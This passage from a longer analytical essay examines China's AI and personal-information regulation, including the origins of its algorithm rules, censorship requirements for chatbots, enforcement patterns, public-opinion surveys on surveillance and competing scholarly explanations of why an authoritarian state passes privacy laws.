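Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the most detailed account of where these provisions came from in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). He traces the algorithm rules to a Party backlash against Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories for each reader, so the Party could no longer be sure that everyone saw the same headlines. Others then added their own concerns. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on work by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous riding. The public was outraged, and within a year the draft rules had a clause on workers' rights.

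Companies influenced the wording too. Regulators began work on the second rule because of face-swapping videos, which most people called deepfakes. The technology company Tencent popularised the blander term "deep synthesis", and the CAC adopted it.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls the process of making these rules a "policy funnel". An event creates a problem, and Party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader, define what kind of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and ministries write the rule. The order varies, and ideas often move back and forth between the stages. Sheehan finds little sign that Xi personally directed these rules. He sees information control as their overriding goal, ahead of dealing with AI's social effects and helping China lead in the technology. His best evidence is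 that China regulated recommendation algorithms first, when few other governments thought them urgent.

Sheehan traces phrases in the finished rules back through state media and academic papers, and supplements this with conversations with people involved. This can show that an idea was circulating before officials adopted it, but not always that it persuaded them. He also studies only rules for public-facing services. Couriers and Baidu could push for changes to those rules, but people outside the police may not have a similar say over police software.

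### Censorship in the models

American officials have paid more attention to what Chinese models' answers include and leave out. In April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed more than 85% of its answers on topics such as democracy, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The committee blamed Chinese law. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

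In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that information control is a core design requirement for Chinese AI. Developers must keep sensitive material out of training data and filter the model's output. Wang cites tests in which Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Xi. These effects can persist when the models are used abroad. Some foreign companies tried and failed to remove the pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model, and a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba also softened criticism of Uganda's government.

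Wang connects this to Chinese diplomacy, citing the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing wants each state's own laws to govern cross-border digital services, and its proposals on global AI governance leave out freedom of expression and access to information.

Tests of this kind don't show why a model gives the answers it does. A model trained on the Chinese internet would pick up some official views even without AI rules, because censors have already removed the alternatives. The select committee also had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as a threat. But the link to regulation is also supported by detailed requirements for generative AI, which a standards committee that works with the CAC published in February 2024. Developers must drop a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also prepare a set of questions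 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

Under the same standard, a model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, many of them about China's political system, history and culture. The regulator therefore wants approved answers to many of these questions, which fits Wang's view that control now extends to what a model presents as fact.

The American critique and Sheehan's account are compatible. Sheehan explains why the rules contain both courier protections and censorship, while the US bodies focus on the part that affects foreign users. Couriers' rest breaks are outside the scope of a select committee report on DeepSeek, but a reader who knew only that report would get a distorted picture of the rules.

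### What regulators have enforced

Political content gets the most systematic checks. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audit models, focusing strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions. For chatbots, filing an algorithm has come to work more like getting a licence, although it is legally a formality. Article 25 of the algorithm provisions requires the regulator to accept complete paperwork within 30 working days. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan read the rise as a sign that the regulator is growing more confident that it can control what models say.

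Controls on speech vary in effectiveness, though. According to Singer and Sheehan, the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. They also suggest that officials may have come to worry less about chatbots, since a forbidden answer reaches one person while a social media post can reach millions. Sheehan writes that in early meetings about filings, CAC officials understood so little of the technology that company staff used metaphors to explain it.

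Users have also benefited from the rules. Platforms added switches to turn off personalised recommendations, which Singer and Sheehan count among the practical results of the algorithm provisions. In September 2025 police penalised a seller of AI training data for handling face data without the required privacy assessment, according to *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the procuratorate's newspaper, 检察日报. The article also describes a Shanghai case in which prosecutors found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes, and treated this as serious harm to the military's image.

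Courts are becoming more useful to people with a complaint against a company. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that covers cloned faces and voices, price discrimination and false statements by chatbots. In CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing explains that anyone who makes a digital double of a person needs that person's authorisation, and that the victim can ask a court for an injunction before the case ends. Claimants generally have to prove fault, which protects developers. The opinion concerns civil disputes, so it gives no one a new way to challenge a police algorithm.

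### Newer rules on labels and companion chatbots

Since September 2025, AI services have had to label what they generate with a visible notice, which mainly helps viewers, and a hidden metadata tag, which helps authorities find out who made and spread a file. 检察日报 quotes Zheng Fei, a law professor, praising the tags for making files easier to trace, and reports that in one cross-border fake news case they cut tracing time from an average of 72 hours to 12. It also cites a survey by an unnamed university in which users' scepticism about content of unknown origin rose by nearly 40% after the rule began. Plenty of AI content on video and livestreaming platforms still has no label.

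A national digital identity scheme has the same double effect. It lets people prove who they are online without giving their details to each company. Singer and Sheehan point out that companies therefore get less data and the government gets more.

The amended Cybersecurity Law put AI into a national cybersecurity statute for the first time. Its AI provision commits the state to support research and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls this a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. But the provision is a statement of policy that gives individuals no rights and sets no limits on how officials use AI.

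In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft put more emphasis on protecting users than the earlier rules did. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a human step in when a user threatens suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. But the draft also required content to follow core socialist values and large services to undergo a security assessment. Like the earlier rules, it covered only services offered to the public.

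### Proposals for a general AI law

A general AI law could cover the government uses that these rules leave out. In March 2024, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and other scholars published a draft law that included use by state organs in a chapter on special applications. Such drafts have no legal force, though Sheehan has found that regulators borrow from academic work.

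More recent proposals concentrate on users and companies. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that scholars at Zhejiang University published a draft AI law in October 2026 that would protect users' rights while easing companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many prior procedures. Zhi wants the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment moved into higher-ranking legislation, which would make them easier to enforce. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which publishes extracts from the same Legal Daily interview, says the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users need clearer definition. The extracts don't mention police or other state organs.

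Hangzhou's draft AI regulation, published in August 2026, proposes standards for AI-assisted public decision-making, according to 黄 (2026) in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. The standards are one item in a draft mainly meant to promote the AI industry, and they would apply only in Hangzhou.

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, then put the plan off while companies caught up with their American rivals. In its 2026 work plan, it promised faster work on a comprehensive law, but the legislature's own plan left the timing of any debate open. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised to speed up the work, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI statute. At its session ending on 6 November, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set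 up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the statutes it adopted.

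## Why would a surveillance state pass privacy laws?

Chinese officials present the PIPL as an answer to fraud, leaks and apps that collect more data than they need. Shortly before the law took effect, an article on the national legislature's website described how it came to be written and cited, among other cases, the death of Xu Yuyu in 2016. Xu, who was 18 and about to start university, had a heart attack and died after learning that a scammer had used her personal details to trick her out of her tuition money.

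Jia points out that Xi Jinping's report to the October 2022 Party Congress mentions personal information only in a passage on public safety, alongside workplace, food and drug safety. The sections on the digital economy, trade and foreign policy leave it out.

China had a real problem with data theft and excessive data collection. In a 2016 survey, 84% of respondents said they had suffered some form of data theft. In 2018, the state-affiliated China Consumers Association examined 100 apps and found that 91 collected more data than they needed. Prosecutors charged more than 28,000 people with personal information crimes between 2019 and 2022. The government probably would not have made this much effort if it had only wanted cover for its own surveillance.

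The comparison with food safety also suggests that privacy laws will place only limited restraint on the state. Food inspectors work for the government and check on producers. Officials who think of privacy in the same way will see criminals and companies as the danger and themselves as the inspectors. They may still correct careless public bodies, and a commentary on the *People's Daily* website acknowledged that state organs as well as firms infringe people's data rights. Most of the enforcement record fits this account, but the censorship of the Shanghai police leak doesn't, because a government mainly concerned with protecting people from fraud would have warned them to expect calls from scammers.

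Foreign analysts often propose other motives: building trust in online business, gaining influence over global data rules, and keeping sensitive data away from foreign governments. None of these is a reason to expect limits on the Chinese police. Jia accepts that each played a part, but thinks that even together they leave too much unexplained. They don't explain why police work so hard to catch people who steal details from delivery slips, or why work on a draft privacy law began in the early 2000s, before China's leaders treated data as a strategic asset.

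### Privacy law as a source of legitimacy

Jia's own explanation, which he calls "authoritarian privacy", is that privacy law helps the Party stay in power. Rulers who don't face competitive elections need other ways to convince people that they deserve to rule. They can respond visibly to complaints, and they gain more credit if they do it through law, which Chinese citizens increasingly expect. China's leaders had already done this with pollution and food safety. On privacy, they present themselves as protecting citizens from criminals, greedy companies and sloppy local governments, and never blame the central leadership.

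Jia thinks this helps the leadership in two ways. It draws attention away from the years when the government let companies collect whatever they liked, and it may make people more forgiving of state surveillance. People who see police cameras everywhere but keep hearing that the government protects privacy have to reconcile the two, and Jia expects many to decide that the cameras protect them too. Privacy law could then become "not a check against, but an enabler for, China's surveillance state".

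On this theory, the law should restrain local officials when their conduct angers people, and leave central programmes alone. The record fits this well, since local officials were punished over Zhengzhou's red health codes and there is no known case against the systems in Xinjiang. The objection to traffic police searching phone records also fits, since Jia notes that drivers had been complaining online about such searches.

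The Shanghai case is harder to explain this way. The city's police are local, so Beijing could have blamed them and taken credit for punishing them, but it kept quiet. Perhaps any public punishment would have reminded people how much data the police hold on everyone. If so, Beijing presents itself as a protector of privacy only when doing so doesn't draw attention to its own surveillance.

The theory also rests mostly on speeches, state media and model cases. These show what message the leadership wanted to send, but not whether anyone believed it.

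### What Chinese people tell pollsters

The best-known comparison of public attitudes is *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021), an online survey of 6,633 people in four countries in August and September 2019. The table gives the share who accepted or supported each item, excluding the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition.

| | China | Germany | UK | US |
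|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| Facial recognition run by central government | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Facial recognition run by private companies | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Government surveillance in general | 52% | 40% | 47% | 38% |

Chinese respondents were the most supportive of government surveillance, but few wanted companies to run facial recognition. The gap in support between the central government and companies was 43 percentage points in China and 5 in the United States. In a January 2021 poll of 1,515 Chinese residents by a think tank at the state-run Beijing News, 87% opposed facial recognition in commercial areas, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021). People with these views might well accept the government as their protector against companies, as Jia's theory requires.

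But the four-country survey took place two years before the PIPL, so the law can't have produced the survey's results. If anything, they suggest that the central government already had much of the trust the law is supposed to build. To show that the law softened criticism, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after it passed, or test whether hearing about it changes people's answers.

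Kostka and colleagues warn that some Chinese respondents may also have hidden their opposition for fear of reprisals, which political scientists call preference falsification. List experiments are one way to avoid this problem. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal whether they do.

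Some list experiments in China find that people don't overstate their support for the Party or trust in government when asked directly, while others find that they overstate it by more than 25 percentage points. The gap between China and the United States on government surveillance was 14 points, so an overstatement in the middle of that range would erase it. But cameras are probably a safer topic than the Party, so people may hide their views less.

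Censorship also affects what people sincerely believe. Someone who has never been able to read about the police app in Xinjiang can honestly support facial recognition, especially since state media have promoted it as a way to catch corrupt officials. And the survey recruited people through mobile apps, often for small rewards, so its respondents were probably comfortable with technology.

Polling in China still has some value despite these problems. The *China Leadership Monitor* notes that researchers still survey political attitudes there, despite a tighter climate under Xi. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) revisited attitudes in the same four countries and found that earlier studies had overlooked a small but significant group who distrust these technologies.

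Newer surveys suggest that views of AI itself strongly affect whether people accept surveillance. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Acceptance of conventional surveillance was about the same in all three. Chinese participants were more accepting only of the AI-powered kinds, including one that publicly shamed offenders. If they had simply been afraid to criticise the authorities, they would presumably have rated conventional surveillance higher too.

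*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about police uses of AI such as live facial recognition and crime prediction. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more likely to support these uses. Trust in institutions and worries about security also mattered. Jungherr concludes that these views are "not just privacy attitudes in disguise". The results combine nine countries and may not hold for China alone. If they do hold there, privacy law is an indirect way to win support for police AI, and praising the technology would work better.

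### Why enforcement swings

China passed the PIPL in the middle of a campaign against its biggest technology companies, which ran from late 2020 to early 2022. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, explains that timing in her 2024 book *High Wire*, where she describes the Chinese system as a "dynamic pyramid". According to Yan's (2025) review of the book, party leaders are at the top of the pyramid, followed by regulators and then companies. Consumers and small businesses are at the bottom and have the least influence.

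China's leaders are powerful, but they are generalists with little time for detail, so they leave most decisions to regulators. While the leaders want growth, a regulator who goes after a successful company risks displeasing them, so regulators do little and problems build up. Companies lobby against stricter enforcement, and censorship mutes public complaints. Eventually there is a crisis, and the leaders demand action. Every agency then wants to prove its loyalty, and no court is strong enough to restrain them, so the agencies go too far. The leaders are slow to hear about the damage to the economy, and when they do, they ease off abruptly. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2021), which presents an early version of this model, compares the pattern to a control system that can only switch between two extremes.

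Zhang gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (*How China Regulates Tech*, 2024). On Christmas Eve 2020, the competition regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating the online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion. When the regulator fined the company $2.8 billion four months later, its shares rose. The announcement had hurt Alibaba far more than the legal penalty.

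In this model, regulators gain from the punishment of companies. Zhang counts them among the campaign's biggest winners because it gave them more power and prestige. Police bureaus that collect data are outside the regulated tier, so only the leadership could restrain them, and it hears about abuses late. One would therefore expect the leadership to do nothing about police data for long periods, then suddenly impose punishments when a local abuse becomes a scandal. This is roughly what happened in Zhengzhou.

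Companies that sell surveillance technology may be safer from a crackdown than Alibaba was, because a crackdown on them would also hurt the police. Zhang told Hendrix that the state had invested in AI companies, supplied facial recognition firms with faces to train on, and been the biggest client of every major one.

Data regulation shows these swings, with the Didi penalty coming after years of light enforcement. Zhang also predicted that AI regulation would stay lax until something went badly wrong, and the softened generative AI measures fit that prediction so far. Regulation of political content has been more consistent. By Zhang's own account, the CAC has steadily issued content rules since 2018, and it continued after the campaign against the companies ended. Enforcement seems to swing where leaders are torn between growth and order, and to stay strict where they see a political threat.

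Reviewers have questioned parts of the argument. Zhang says the CAC has less capacity than older ministries. Yeo, in another review titled *High Wire*, finds this odd for an agency so powerful and so close to the Party. Yeo also doubts Zhang's suggestion that light American regulation will encourage China to keep its own rules light, because Xi links cybersecurity so closely to national security.

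Yan objects to the word "regulation". When Yan did research in China more than a decade ago, online companies typically kept a room for the police in their offices, and officers who wanted immediate control could unplug the broadband. Companies must now also have a Party branch, which in Yan's view makes regulation in the Western sense largely redundant. If Yan is right, fines and lawsuits are only part of the state's control over companies, and even a company that wins in court may not be free to refuse the police.

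### The "state-driven" model

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argues that the United States follows a market-driven model and mostly trusts companies, while the European Union follows a rights-driven model centered on the individual. China, in her account, follows a state-driven model, using technology and its regulation to serve growth, stability and Party control. One would expect a privacy law in such a system to give the government more control over companies without binding the government itself, and China's has not bound the police.

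Calling China's system "state-driven" leaves out a good deal, though. Parts of the PIPL resemble the EU's GDPR, so the system includes a rights-based law, which people have used against companies. The state also consists of many bodies, which sometimes correct each other. The state-driven model doesn't explain why they do so, but Jia's theory does.

Police also use surveillance in countries outside the state-driven model. Kostka and colleagues reported that the FBI could search 641 million facial images without a warrant, and that major British police forces used live face-tracking. But opponents there can organise and sometimes win. In 2020 the city of Portland banned its police from using facial recognition.

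### Consent or control

All these accounts have to address how little open opposition China has to surveillance and AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that the quiet reflects "control, not consent". A survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. Wang cautions against taking this result at face value, because the state censors criticism and has dismantled the groups that might organise it. Since 2012 it has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists.

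Wang's most telling example is Lao Dongyan, the law professor who got face scans made optional at her housing compound. She later warned that a proposed national digital identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Wang also describes a man who went to a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023 dressed as a surveillance camera. Onlookers saw the police questioning him, and the public never learned what happened to him.

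Wang accepts that people can complain about some things, such as scams and lost jobs. In one case that got wide attention, a Chinese court ruled that a company could not use AI taking over a worker's job as grounds for firing the worker. But the complaints can't grow into an independent movement. Surveillance makes organising even harder, since people who want to organise against it must first find and contact each other where the state can see them.

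This argument explains Lao's treatment better than Jia's theory does. A government confident that its privacy law had won people over would have less need to silence a law professor. Still, censorship can show that the state fears criticism, but not how many people agree with it. Wang offers no estimate of hidden opposition, and some of the approval in the polls may be sincere.

The two accounts can both be true. The government lets people complain about companies and responds with laws and fines, but it censors complaints about the police. This would explain why so many people in the Beijing News poll felt free to reject commercial facial recognition.

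### From sham to strategy

Well before the PIPL, Western scholars doubted that Chinese privacy rules would restrain the state. Jia quotes a 2015 study for the European Parliament by Paul de Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou, who found that data protection in China was aimed "exclusively at the individual as consumer". Horsley, ARTICLE 19 and much of the press coverage raised similar doubts about the PIPL in 2021.

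At the time, commentators usually explained the laws as a means of control. According to Zhang, some Western reporters saw the campaign against technology companies as an attack on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, or as a way for the Party to tighten its hold on private business. Jia writes that when Chinese regulators cited privacy, commentators tended to treat it as a sham. Other analysts read the PIPL mainly as a national security law.

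From 2022 the explanations became more varied. Creemers pointed to a legal order without fundamental rights, and Sheehan traced the AI rules to journalists, scholars and companies as well as the Party. Jia's main explanation was public anger, while Zhang looked at what officials stood to gain or lose. These writers took the protections against companies more seriously than the early coverage had, and some noted that local officials could be punished too. None concluded that the law restrains the security services.

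So the explanation changed much more than the verdict did. In 2026 Yaqiu Wang again emphasised state control, but used it to explain why so few people object in public rather than why the government passed the law. Wang was writing after the United States and China agreed in May to cooperate on AI "guardrails", and warned American negotiators against treating Beijing's priorities as those of everyone in China.

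This long-standing agreement deserves some caution because most of these writers rely on the same statutes and published cases. Foreign commentators would have had trouble finding out if the police had quietly become stricter about how their own officers use data.
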